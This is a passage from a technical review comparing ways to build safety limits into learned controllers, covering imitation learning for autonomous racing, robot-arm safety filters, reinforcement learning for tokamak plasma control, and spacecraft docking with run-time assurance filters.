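Violations fall as the penalty weight rises, as the derivation predicts. The network with a weight of 100 came closest to the best safe plan but still broke the limits in 10% of episodes. Another network had a larger average error but broke them in no episodes, because violations depend more on whether an error crosses a limit than on its size.

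Training with a penalty weight of 1,000 came close to the alternating method on both measures. So the main advantage of alternating in this example is that it needed fewer steps and worked at every setting tried, whereas the penalty weight had to be found by trial.

### Alternating imitation and safety steps

The alternating method never adds the two aims together. In iteration *t*, the training algorithm

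1. takes one gradient step that brings the network's outputs closer to the expert's labels
2. computes the network's new output in each training state and projects it onto the safe action set, which gives a safety target
3. takes *K* gradient steps that reduce the squared distance between the outputs and these targets
4. moves on to the next iteration, in which *K* may be larger.

Suppose the cart policy outputs −2.86 and the imitation step moves it halfway to the label of +1, to −0.93, which exceeds the limit by 1.93. If each safety step halves the excess, eight steps reduce it to less than 0.01. The label doesn't affect these steps, so the output doesn't settle between the label and the limit as it does with the penalty.

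The next imitation step moves the output away from the limit again, so a fixed number of safety steps always leaves a small excess. In the theory, *K* therefore grows with the logarithm of *t*. If each step halves the excess, log₂(*t* + 2) steps divide it by *t* + 2, and it shrinks toward zero as training continues. In the racing experiment, *K* grew from 1 to 8.

#### Fixed and refreshed targets

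The algorithm can keep the safety targets fixed through all *K* steps or recompute them before every step by projecting the current outputs. The choice matters when the network can't reach all its targets, as with the two cart states that share one output.

Suppose that output is −3.08 when the safety steps begin. It is within the limit of −2.86, so the target in that state is −3.08 itself. In the state with the limit of −3.30, the target is −3.30. If both targets stay fixed, the outputs settle halfway between them, at −3.19. More steps don't help, because the first target keeps pulling the outputs toward −3.08, which was only the starting value.

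With refreshed targets, the target for the state that is already safe is the network's current output, so only the unsafe state changes the network. The output approaches −3.30, which is safe in both states.

Refreshing the targets greatly reduced violations in racing. With the same number of safety steps, fixed targets led to violations in 44 of 720 episodes and refreshed targets in 7. Taking a single safety step after each imitation step led to violations in 84 of 720 episodes, while taking a constant seven led to violations in 9 of 360, so the logarithmic growth in steps that the theory calls for was not important over 300 rounds.

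These safety steps increase the computation needed for training. Near the end, eight safety steps follow each imitation step, and each safety step covers 16 states, for a total of 128 uses of the filter.

### How strong the comparison with penalties is

At its best weight of 0.1, the penalty method had about six times the violation rate of the alternating method. The gap was similar when the two methods used the same amount of compute, with 41 violations for the penalty method and 7 for the alternating method. Cao and Borrelli calculate a probability of 0.0087 that a gap this large between the two methods' seeds would arise by chance. They did not test the strongest version of the penalty method, which would have combined its best weight with matched compute.

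The weight also matters for the alternating method, where it sets the size of the safety steps. At weights of 1 and below, 137 of 1,080 episodes had violations, little better than plain imitation. At weights of 10 and 100, 13 of 1,080 did. Cao and Borrelli conclude that the weight only has to be large enough, which is easier to achieve than a precise balance, but they tried no value above 100.

They added three of the six seeds at weight 10 after seeing the first sweep's results. The first three seeds had no violations, and the added three had 7 in 360 episodes, or 2%. The added seeds give a fairer estimate because the choice of weight did not depend on them. Their violation rate is still well below the 5.8% of the best penalty.

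Two other versions of the penalty did no better. One automatically raised the weight while the filter was still correcting the policy, and ended with violations in 13% or 16% of episodes, depending on its settings. The other reduced the step size as the theory requires for a weight of 10, but its policy never learned to drive properly and had violations in 271 of 360 episodes.

The bias derived above shrinks as the weight grows, so something else in the training must have made the penalty do worse at a weight of 10 than at 0.1. The two methods also used different optimisation algorithms for the safety term, so separating the steps may not account for the whole difference between them.

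### The gain came through the data

Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the alternating method brings the outputs within the limits in all training states and keeps them close to those of the best safe policy. The proof assumes fixed training data and convex safe action sets, in which any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. It also assumes that each safety step moves the outputs mainly toward the safe set.

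They point out that racing does not meet these conditions. The filter corrected the policy in only 6 to 7.5% of the states used for the safety steps. Because all states share the same weights, a step that corrects one output also changes the others, and 88 to 95% of the squared change fell on states that needed no correction. The alternating method also stalled on the double integrator when they altered it so that only 1.5% of states needed correcting, compared with about 70% in the version that worked.

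To find out why the method still worked in racing, the researchers trained a new policy by plain imitation on the data DAgger had collected during a run with alternating steps. This policy had no safety term and left the track in 13 of 360 episodes. A policy trained the same way on data from a plain imitation run left it in 110 of 360, so the data from the alternating run accounted for most of the gain.

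Their explanation is that the safety steps are largest early on, when DAgger is still filling its collection. The policy then visits different states, and the expert's labels in those states are safer. They did not repeat the test with data from the penalty runs, so it is unclear whether the penalty fails because those runs collect worse data.

The result may therefore not hold for an engineer who has only a fixed set of recordings, as is common with human drivers, because the gain comes from collecting new ones. The mathematical guarantee does cover fixed recordings, but only in the states they contain, and the car will encounter others. Cao and Borrelli themselves call a runtime filter "a sensible fallback".

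### A penalty from a learned monitor

The filter in this study needs a model of the car and the full state, including the exact position on the track. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) had already tested a penalty that needs neither a known model nor a policy with access to the full state.

They trained two further networks, one to predict the car's next state and the other to estimate the probability *p* that a state is safe, meaning that the car can still complete its task from there. The policy's loss is the usual imitation error minus λ log *p* for the predicted next state, so it rises steeply when that state is unlikely to be safe. After training, only the policy runs.

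The labels for the safety network come from the car's own runs. All states in a successful run are safe. A state in a failed run may have been safe too, because the car could have made its mistake later. The algorithm therefore discards states from failed runs that lie among states from successful runs, and labels the rest unsafe. This method requires violations during training because it uses the failed runs to locate the limit.

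In the hardest test, the policy received velocity measurements and images from a front camera, but not its position. It completed 50 consecutive laps within 80 rounds of DAgger, while plain imitation never completed more than 10. Its average lap took 5.665 s, against 4.805 s for the expert, which had the full state. The camera probably accounts for much of this difference, because the policy's lap times were similar to the expert's in a test with the full state and ten times the penalty weight.

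The evidence is weaker than in the 2026 study. All tests began from the same starting state, and Cao and colleagues stopped training when the policy completed 50 laps for the second time. Performance peaked at around 100 rounds and could fall afterward, so they reported a policy from a high point in unstable training. They mention high variation between runs, but also fewer failures overall across several repetitions.

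### Imitation policies with a filter only in operation

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) tested runtime supervision alone on imitation policies, which propose a sequence of actions at a time. Before the robot carries out the next part of the sequence, a filter checks that the robot won't hit anything during the movement, including between time steps, and that it can still stop safely afterward. If either check fails, the robot carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed.

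They measured safe success, the share of episodes in which the robot completes its task without a violation. In two simulated mazes, the policy had learned from data that included wall collisions. In a third task, a simulated robot arm had to pick a can out of clutter and place it in a bin. The table includes both types of network they used for the arm: a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, and ACT, which is based on a transformer.

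| Task and policy | Safe success, filter off (%) | Safe success, filter on (%) | Average time steps, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion policy | 15 | 97 | 278 → 310 |
| Large maze, diffusion policy | 15 | 95 | 470 → 532 |
| Can, diffusion policy | 58 | 68 | 723 → 1,385 |
| Can, ACT | 62 | 58 | 1,435 → 1,294 |

The filter prevented all collisions. In the mazes it had little effect on performance, since the policy could already find the way and needed only small corrections. With the can, the unfiltered policies often succeeded by pushing the clutter aside, which the filter doesn't allow. With the filter, the diffusion policy took almost twice as long because the filter kept rejecting its movements.

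Across eight versions of each policy type, the filter changed safe success by between −18 and +16 percentage points. Some weaker policies improved with the filter and some of the strongest got worse, so a policy's score without a filter poorly predicts its score with one.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) argue that filtered policies fail because corrections push the robot into states that no demonstration covers. They compared a barrier-function filter, which steers the robot away from a moving obstacle, with one that only slows or stops the robot on its planned path. In simulation, the robot completed 4% of its tasks with the barrier-function filter and 69 to 72% with braking. Their policies receive positions but no speeds, so a robot that has slowed down is still in a state that the demonstrations cover. However, braking is of little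 use if a fixed obstacle blocks the path.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed such an obstacle in the way of a real robot arm. With a barrier-function filter on, the arm never collided, but policies trained on ordinary demonstrations completed only 5% or 40% of episodes, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues then replaced some of these demonstrations with ones that reached the goal along different paths, keeping the total the same. Completion rose to 65–75% when the varied paths were recorded without an obstacle in the way, and to 75–90% when the demonstrations went around one.

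Like the racing result, Huang and colleagues' result depended on which states were in the training data. But they used no limits in training, and their policies did not become safe without the filter. With the filter off in one of the two tasks, the arm collided in 20 to 35% of episodes, and in 50 to 65% when the obstacles differed from those in training.

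## Fusion plasma control: limits in the reward and in episode termination

In the racing experiments, the safety term competed with an expert's labels. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of labels, so engineers can write the limit into the reward or end a training episode as soon as the policy exceeds it. Two groups did this for tokamaks, ring-shaped fusion research machines that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields, and then ran the trained policies on the real machines.

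One run of a tokamak, called a discharge, lasted a few seconds at most in these experiments. The main danger is a disruption, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. Even a few disruptions could permanently damage the inside of ITER, the large tokamak that 35 nations are building.

### A predicted instability as the limit

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to reach the highest plasma pressure that does not cause a tearing instability. In this instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, often leading to a disruption. Physics simulations of it are too slow to use during a discharge, so the group had trained a neural network on past discharges to predict it. The network takes plasma measurements and the planned control commands as input. It predicts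 the normalised pressure, β_N, and outputs a "tearability" *T* between 0 and 1, which is higher when a tearing instability is more likely 25 ms later.

This predictor is a safety monitor that outputs a score, but it is learned from data and is sometimes wrong. Unlike a barrier function, it doesn't define a control invariant set. It looks only 25 ms ahead, so even if the plasma is below the threshold now, it may be impossible to keep it there.

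The policy sets two things, the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the plasma, which describes how D-shaped its cross-section is. Its reward is

*R* = β_N  if *T* < *k*

*R* = *k* − *T*  otherwise

where *k* is the threshold. With *k* = 0.5, a pressure of 1.7 at a tearability of 0.49 earns 1.7, while a pressure of 2.3 at a tearability of 0.51 earns −0.01. The quadratic penalty in the racing study costs almost nothing just past the limit, but this reward drops sharply there. Above the threshold, pressure no longer counts, and only a lower tearability improves the reward.

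Each training iteration started from a plasma state drawn at random from past experiments. The predictor stood in for the plasma and calculated the pressure and tearability that would follow the policy's action, so training caused no real disruptions. Seo and colleagues then checked the policy on 1,000 recorded states. It lowered the predicted tearability in 98.6% of the states above 0.5 and raised the predicted pressure in 90.7% of those below 0.5. The policy had clearly learned the reward, but the check used the same predictor as the training, so it is weak evidence of how the policy would perform on a real plasma.

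### Three thresholds on the real machine

A lower threshold makes the policy give up pressure sooner, and a higher one lets it accept more predicted risk in return for pressure. Seo and colleagues tried three values on DIII-D:

| Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure held at 2.3 | Tearing instability at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Conventional, pressure held at 1.7 | Stable |
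| Policy, *k* = 0.2 | Tearability below 0.2 until 5 s, large instability at 5.5 s, disruption |
| Policy, *k* = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end, tearability just below 0.5 |
| Policy, *k* = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, tearability around 0.7 after 3.5 s |

The strictest threshold led to a disruption. The predictor could forecast the instability 300 ms ahead, and the policy tried to reduce the beam power, but the power was already at its lower limit. The operators had set this limit to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state, but the training had not included it. A policy trained with *k* = 0.2 often cuts the power, so it often reached the limit, which then blocked the action it had learned to rely on. If the training had included the limit, the policy might have learned to make more use of the plasma's shape, but Seo and colleagues did not test this.

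In a further discharge, the researchers added a steady 1.8 MW of radio-frequency heating. Control of the plasma current failed at 3.1 s for reasons unrelated to the policy, and tearability briefly rose above the threshold. The policy brought tearability down again, but the plasma later disrupted because its current was too low.

Each threshold was tested in only one discharge, so the effect of the threshold can't be separated from chance. Seo and colleagues argue that one discharge contains many control cycles and therefore provides more evidence than a conventional discharge with fixed settings. That is a fair point about how the policy responds to changes in the plasma, but each discharge still gives only one result on whether the plasma disrupts.

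### The missing comparison at DIII-D

The discharge with *k* = 0.5 had a higher time-integrated pressure than the stable conventional one. But the conventional controllers aimed for a fixed pressure and did not account for tearability, so they do not represent runtime supervision alone. A fair test would have kept the conventional controller's pressure target at 2.3 and added a filter that cut the beam power whenever tearability passed 0.5. Such a filter might have worked, since the predictor could have given 200 ms of warning in the discharge that failed.

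An earlier DIII-D experiment came close to this with a controller that switched the beam power according to a predicted tearing risk, without reinforcement learning. Seo and colleagues report a higher pressure than in that experiment and a much higher fusion gain, which they take to be proportional to β_N/*q*₉₅². The safety factor *q*₉₅ describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the ring near the plasma's edge. Reducing it from about 4 in the earlier experiment to 3 in the new one raises the gain by 78% at equal pressure, regardless of the controller.

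A lower *q*₉₅ also makes tearing more likely, so the policy had the harder task. But the two experiments used different predictors, and only the policy could change the plasma's shape, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using the limit in training.

### Ending the episode at a limit

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes policies trained to control the current, position and shape of the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Each policy reads magnetic sensors and sends voltage commands to 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The policies were trained entirely in a simulator, mostly in episodes of up to one second.

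An episode ends early if the simulated machine breaks an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that it also ends early if the plasma is too far from its target or the simulator fails to solve its equations. The simulator takes five steps per action and checks the conditions at each step, so it can also catch violations between actions.

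At each step, the policy receives a reward between 0 and 0.01, depending on how closely the plasma matches its targets. A perfect match for one second, or 10,000 steps, gives a total of 100. If the episode terminates, the policy receives no further reward, and Degrave and colleagues also deduct a large penalty.

The penalty is important because the algorithm discounts the future. It multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. Even with perfect control forever, the future is worth only

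0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1

Without a penalty, a violation could therefore never cost the policy more than 1.

Discounting also determines how early the policy learns to avoid a violation. A penalty 100 steps (10 ms) ahead counts for 37% of its value, and one 50 ms ahead for less than 1%. This is probably early enough for TCV's fastest instability, which in one experiment grew at a rate of 1.4 kHz, or by a factor of 2.7 about every 0.7 ms. A machine like the cart, however, has to brake one second before the wall. With the same discount setting and control rate, the penalty would have almost no weight while braking could still help.

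No episode continues past a limit, so the policy also never practises recovering from the other side of it.

### When ending early pays

Ending an episode when the controller crosses a limit can train it to cross that limit if most rewards are negative. Suppose the cart loses a point every second until it reaches its destination. Hitting the wall ends the episode and stops the losses, so a policy that can't yet find the destination may learn to crash.

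If a policy receives a negative reward *r* at every step and the discount factor is γ, its return from continuing indefinitely is *r*/(1 − γ). Ending the episode with a penalty of size *P* gives a higher return whenever *P* is smaller than −*r*/(1 − γ).

If a disruption ended the episode, the DIII-D reward could favor disrupting over continuing. With *k* = 0.5, the reward is −0.3 per step while the plasma is stuck at a tearability of 0.8. At a discount factor of 0.99, continuing indefinitely gives a return of −30, so a disruption with a penalty of 10 would give a higher return. On TCV, every ordinary step earns zero or more and only termination earns a negative reward, so ending early never increases the return.

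Rewards that are never negative have a different weakness, because a policy can collect them by staying safe and not attempting the difficult part of its task. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, had this problem when they trained a policy on a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The policy had to enlarge a small plasma resting against the inner wall and detach it from the wall. Holding the plasma against the wall already earned a good reward, so the researchers added 1 to the reward at every step after the plasma detached.

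*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar delay in simulated TCV training. The policy scored about 80 out of 100 without detaching the plasma and took several days to learn to detach it.

Adishchev and colleagues also distinguish episodes that break a limit from episodes that reach the time limit of 1.2 s, which carry no penalty. If both counted as terminations, a policy would lose reward for successfully controlling the plasma until the end of the episode.

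### Several limits in one reward

A reward that simply averages its parts lets the policy make up for a nearly overloaded coil with accurate tracking elsewhere. Degrave and colleagues therefore give the worst part more weight. Adishchev and colleagues do the same, weighting a part with score *r* in proportion to e^(−5*r*). Their parts include the margin between each coil's current and its maximum.

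With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the weights are 0.03 and 0.97, and the combined reward is 0.22, whereas a plain average would be 0.55. Raising the lower score to 0.3 increases the reward to 0.33, but raising the higher one to 1.0 doesn't increase it.

A strict reward can also be too hard to learn from. Tracey and colleagues narrowed the range of errors that earn an appreciable reward. For a plasma that started close to its target, this cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. In a harder task, the policy had to create a second X-point (a point where the field that shapes the plasma vanishes) and move it toward the first. Policies trained with the strict reward from the start usually failed at this. Training with the looser reward first and the strict one afterward cut the error in the X-points' positions from 0.67 to 0.29 cm. An engineer who wants a strict safety threshold may likewise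 have to start training with a looser one, although these rewards measured accuracy, not safety.

### Keeping the policy where the simulator is reliable

Degrave and colleagues also used rewards and terminations to keep the policy away from states that their simulator represents poorly. For example, TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changes direction and the policy requests too little voltage. This was hard to model, so they added a reward for keeping currents away from zero. The policy learned to request a high voltage whenever a current had to change direction, so the current passed through zero quickly.

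Limits that nobody specifies have no effect on training. In early TCV experiments, the policy used one set of coils to do the work of another, which exerted electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. Degrave and colleagues then added a reward for keeping the currents in the two central coils similar. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the TCV work to argue that engineers must specify all operating constraints, even those that seem obvious to an expert.

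### Protection in operation

Tracey and colleagues point out that the control system does not compute the reward during operation. Neither the reward nor the termination conditions can stop a trained policy from breaking a limit.

At DIII-D, the conventional control system converted the policy's two commands into coil currents and beam powers. It also kept *q*₉₅ and the beams' torque within set bounds and enforced the minimum beam power. Seo and colleagues do not describe a filter that would override the policy when tearability was high.

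At TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy after 0.087 s. Degrave and colleagues say their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For tokamaks that can't tolerate disruptions, they recommend a fallback controller or an interlock, which shuts the machine down when it leaves its limits.

In the main TCV test, the typical error was 0.62 kA in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape, well within the accuracy targets of 5 kA and 2 cm. A policy trained with terminations can therefore control a real tokamak without a filter correcting its actions. But Degrave and colleagues give no count of violations, and they didn't compare this approach with training without terminations or with runtime supervision alone. It is therefore unclear whether the terminations made the policy safer, or whether a filter added after training would have worked as well.

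### Tokamak experiments in 2025 and 2026

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, applied reinforcement learning to magnetic control on DIII-D. Their reward is 1 when the plasma matches its target shape and falls toward 0 as the shapes diverge. The machine's conventional system for fast vertical stabilisation could keep running alongside the policy. In one discharge, they switched this system off at 3 s, and the policy controlled the plasma as well as before until the end. This directly tested whether the policy depended on the stabiliser, but only in one discharge, and the stabiliser adds its own commands instead of filtering the policy's.

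*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) uses the tearing predictor during operation rather than in the reward. Its controller uses the predicted risk to aim the mirrors of a microwave heating system and suppress the instability before it starts.

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, used reinforcement learning only to plan. They trained a model on 311 discharges, only five of them in the high-performance range, and used it to design plasma shutdowns with a high probability of avoiding several instability limits. On TCV, these plans significantly improved the current and energy remaining when the plasma ended. Engineers can check each plan against the limits before the discharge because it is fixed in advance.

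On the EXL-50U tokamak, the policy in *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) kept the plasma's current and position stable. Its training included no explicit constraints, so the machine needed a conventional fallback controller and an interlock. This setup is close to using runtime supervision alone, but the paper has no second policy trained with the limits for comparison.

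The EAST policy of Adishchev and colleagues uses limits in several ways. Its output range reflects what the power supplies can deliver, its reward includes the coils' margins, and episodes end if, for example, the plasma current is more than 50 kA from its target. In 1,024 simulated tests, the policy detached the plasma from the wall in 86% of cases and kept it detached to the end in 58%. For target currents above 300 kA, it kept the plasma detached to the end in only 28% of cases, and Adishchev and colleagues believe that many of these targets cannot be reached without extra heating. In the three discharges described in detail, the highest coil current was 11.1 kA, against a limit of 12.5 kA. They have not yet tested the policy on the real machine.

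## Spacecraft docking: a monitor in the training loop and dependence on it

Neither tokamak group compared its policy with one trained without the limits, so it is unclear what the limits added. Hamilton and colleagues designed their 2022 study around that comparison. They trained 880 policies in simulation, in groups of ten that differed only in random seed. The groups differed in the task, the learning algorithm, the filter and how training used it. They then ran each trained policy through 100 test episodes, both with the filter on and with it off.

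In the easiest task, a motor keeps a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. In the other two, a spacecraft docks with another in 2D or 3D. The algorithms were PPO, which is on-policy and learns only from the current policy's actions, and SAC, which is off-policy and also learns from stored actions of earlier policies.

### The docking speed limit

The spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 m from its target. It docks if it comes within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s, and arriving faster counts as a crash. The monitor limits its speed *v* according to its distance *d* from the target:

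*v* ≤ 0.2 + 2*n* · *d*

Here *n* is the angular rate of the target's orbit, 0.001027 radians per second. The limit is 0.51 m/s at 150 m, 0.41 m/s at 100 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m. The last value is above the docking speed, so a spacecraft can obey the limit throughout its approach and still crash, and the policy has to learn the final braking itself.

The reward is 0.0125 for each metre of approach and 1 for docking, with 1 subtracted for crashing, leaving the area or running out of time. Because the algorithms discount later rewards, training favours a faster approach when speeding is not penalised.

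### Switching to a backup or making the smallest change

Hamilton and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter described for the cart. A switching filter switches to a backup controller when the proposed thrust is unsafe. A smallest-change filter replaces the proposed thrust with the closest one that its barrier constraints permit.

Suppose the spacecraft is 100 m from its target and approaching at 0.40 m/s when the controller outputs full thrust toward the target. One second of that thrust would add 0.083 m/s, but the speed limit at the end of that second is just under 0.405 m/s. A filter that made only the change needed to respect the limit would allow about a twentieth of the thrust. A switching filter would discard the controller's output entirely.

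The smallest-change filter also intervenes earlier than the switching filter. Without a filter, two groups of PPO policies each averaged only about one violation of the 2D speed limit per episode. The switching filter intervened once per episode on one group, while the smallest-change filter intervened 135 times per episode on the other.

Each kind of filter had one version that checks a formula for the control invariant set and another that, like the racing filter, simulates the backup controller to see whether the spacecraft would stay safe. Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent training results from the switching filter that used a formula. They suggest that a filter that intervenes only at the last moment leaves the policy freer to explore, so it trains on more varied data. Krasowski and colleagues reached a similar view in their own benchmark. Replacing unsafe actions with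 a failsafe action and adding a penalty was among their best methods, and they advise against projection, partly because it intervened more often.

### Five ways to write the learning record

The study compared five training set-ups:

| Set-up | Filter in training | Action in the record | Deduction from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | Proposed | None |
| Violation penalty | No | Proposed | When the policy breaks a limit |
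| Filter only | Yes | Proposed | None |
| Intervention penalty | Yes | Proposed | When the filter intervenes |
| Corrected record | Yes | Applied | None |

A plain policy tested with the filter on is runtime supervision alone, the baseline that was missing from the cruise-control, racing and tokamak experiments.

Training on a corrected record worked very badly for PPO, even though such a record contains only safe actions that actually produced the recorded reward. On the pendulum, these PPO policies needed 28 interventions per episode, and with the filter off they left the permitted range after an average of 65 of 200 steps. SAC policies trained on the same kind of record almost never needed the filter and stayed within the range for all 200 steps without it.

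The difference follows from how PPO learns. Its network outputs the centre μ of a bell curve with spread σ, and the algorithm draws the proposed action from that curve. It then compares the outcome with the outcome it expected. The difference is called the advantage, *A*. A recorded action *a* moves the centre in proportion to

*A* · (*a* − μ) / σ²

PPO moves the centre of the curve toward the recorded action when the outcome is better than expected, and away from it when the outcome is worse. Actions drawn from the curve fall equally often on either side of the centre, so if PPO's estimates of the outcome are slightly too high everywhere, the resulting errors cancel over many records.

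Actions applied by a filter all lie on the same side, so these errors add up. Suppose the cart policy's centre is +1, its spread is 1, and the filter applies −2.86. The factor multiplying *A* is −3.86. If the cart does better than expected, the centre moves down toward the safe action, as intended, but if it does worse, the centre moves up, further into the unsafe range. The filter will still apply −2.86 next time, so the higher proposal has no bad consequence that could correct it.

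The docking results fit this explanation. With the formula-based switching filter in 2D, the average correction for PPO policies with a corrected record was 12.8, although thrust in each direction can only range from −1 to 1. The proposed actions had drifted far beyond what the thrusters could produce. Hamilton and colleagues instead think the failure occurred because constant intervention near the limits kept PPO from exploring alternatives. Both effects may have contributed.

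SAC estimates the value of an action in a given state regardless of how that action was chosen, so it can learn from the applied action. Krasowski and colleagues likewise advise recording the applied action only with off-policy algorithms, such as SAC. In their benchmark, recording the applied action improved results when the filter projected actions but worsened them when the filter replaced actions. Recording the proposed action with a penalty worked best, although they warn that this approach could fail in other environments.

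Hamilton and colleagues left one further record for future work. It would add an estimate of the rejected action's outcome, so the policy could learn why the action is unsafe without carrying it out.

### Success with the filter on and off

Hamilton and colleagues count a policy as dependent if its success or return drops significantly when the filter is off. The table gives the results for PPO in 2D docking, with a switching filter that simulates its backup:

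| Set-up | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Interventions per episode, filter on | Violations per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.73 | 0.27 | 191 | 144 |
| Violation penalty | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Filter only | 0.92 | 0.34 | 137 | 148 |
| Intervention penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 | 108 | 148 |
| Corrected record | 0.02 | 0 | 456 | 90 |

Violations are counted in time steps, so one episode can contain many. The success rate in operation was 0.73 when the filter was used only in operation, and 0.92 when it was also used in training. But the network had learned little about the limit, and its success rate fell to 0.34 without the filter. Penalising the filter's interventions during training reduced this drop but did not eliminate it.

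In 2D, with a smallest-change filter on, policies trained without a penalty docked in 96% of episodes, taking 327 seconds on average. A spacecraft that flies exactly at the speed limit needs roughly 250 to 360 seconds, depending on where it starts. The filter intervened in 88% of steps, so these policies evidently kept pushing forward and relied on it to control their speed. With the filter off, they broke the limits in 92% of steps and docked in only 23% of episodes.

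A policy can dock successfully without its safety filter and still depend on the filter to stay within the limits. With the formula-based switching filter, PPO policies trained without a penalty docked in 85% of episodes with the filter on and 83% with it off, and their average return didn't fall. By the study's own test, these policies are independent. But without the filter they broke the limits in 155 of 230 steps, although they slowed down in time to dock. An engineer who wants to remove a filter therefore has to count violations as well as successful dockings.

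### When a penalty prevents dependence

Hamilton and colleagues answer the question of whether policies become dependent with "sometimes". Even within an affected group, it varied with the random seed. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely, but how much it helped depended on the filter and the task:

| Task and filter (PPO, intervention penalty) | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Violations per episode, filter off |
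|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switching, formula | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| 2D, switching, simulation | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| 2D, smallest change, formula | 0.93 | 0.80 | 153 |
| 2D, smallest change, simulation | 0.95 | 0.77 | 156 |
| 3D, switching, formula | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 3D, switching, simulation | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 3D, smallest change, formula | 0.89 | 0.89 | 6.0 |
| 3D, smallest change, simulation | 0.03 | 0 | 78 |

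In the last row, the badly built filter was at fault. It intervened at every step and rarely let any policy dock. Policies trained with a violation penalty and no filter were nearly safe on their own and docked in 80% of episodes, but they docked in only 3% once this filter was on.

The small penalty for interventions probably explains some of the remaining dependence. In docking, each intervention subtracts only 0.001 from the reward, so the 108 interventions in the second row subtract about 0.11 in total, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. The penalty for breaking the speed limit is at least 0.1 per step, which is at least a hundred times as large. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary these amounts.

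The good 3D results may be partly due to the filter not always enforcing the speed limit. With the simulation-based switching filter on, 3D policies trained without a penalty had an average return of −33. Without the deduction for speeding, the reward can't total less than about −3.3, so these policies must have often exceeded the limit despite the filter. If the larger deduction also applied when penalised policies exceeded the limit in training, they had a much stronger incentive to slow down than their 2D counterparts.

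No group of SAC policies docked in more than 11% of episodes, so their success rates show little about dependence on the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues say SAC's poor results are partly explained by the reward values, which the designers of the docking tasks had chosen with PPO in mind. They found dependence more common with PPO, but SAC's violation counts suggest otherwise. In 2D docking with an intervention penalty, SAC policies had 341 violations per episode when the simulation-based switching filter was turned off.

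### Penalising violations without a filter

Training with a violation penalty and no filter was the most consistently effective set-up, which is the finding least favourable to filtered training. With PPO, all eight groups trained this way averaged between 0.9 and 1.3 violations per docking episode with the filter off, while the averages for the eight groups with an intervention penalty ranged from 1.0 to 156. With SAC, the violation penalty led to fewer violations than the intervention penalty in all eight comparisons, often by a wide margin.

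The ranking by success rate is less clear. With the filter off, PPO policies trained with an intervention penalty docked more often in six of the eight comparisons, though by less than two percentage points in two of them. Chance also has a large effect on these figures. The filter does not affect training with a violation penalty, so the four such groups in 2D should differ only by chance, yet their success rates were 68, 69, 76 and 93%. A difference of 20 points between two set-ups is therefore weak evidence, even with ten seeds each. The drops between filter on and filter off are more reliable because they compare the same policies.

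The comparison also changes two things at once, since the violation penalty is used without a filter and is a hundred times as large. A filter combined with an equally large penalty might have done as well.

Hamilton and colleagues make an exception for training in which exploration itself must be safe, for example on real hardware. In that case, they advise keeping the filter in training and penalising its interventions. They do not report how many violations the unfiltered policies caused during training, so it is unclear how much damage the filter would have prevented.

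In seven of the eight combinations of filter and docking task, PPO policies trained with a violation penalty or with the filter alone docked more often with the filter on at runtime than policies trained with neither. In the eighth, the filter blocked nearly all docking.

Runtime supervision alone can still be enough for safety. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes a policy that inspects another spacecraft by flying around it. The policy was trained without regard to safety, but a filter kept it safe in a test where a drone reproduced the simulated flight. Such a policy needs the filter. In an example episode from *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), a policy trained without one completed its inspection and stayed within most limits but exceeded the speed limit.

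A policy's dependence on the filter may not be a defect if the filter will always stay on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and operation so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoids needless corrections. *FAITH* (2026), which uses a learned filter, reports a lower return and slightly less safety when PPO did not train through the filter. But a policy that depends on the filter has no protection of its own if the filter fails.

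### Unfair comparisons in earlier studies

Hamilton and colleagues undertook the study because they distrusted published claims for safe training methods. When they tried to replicate studies with the original code, they found three practices that favoured the new method:

- giving only the safe method an easier range of starting states
- letting the ordinary policy continue after a crash, so that it also had to learn how to behave in states from which no real machine recovers
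- tuning the settings of the safe method and leaving those of the ordinary one at their defaults.

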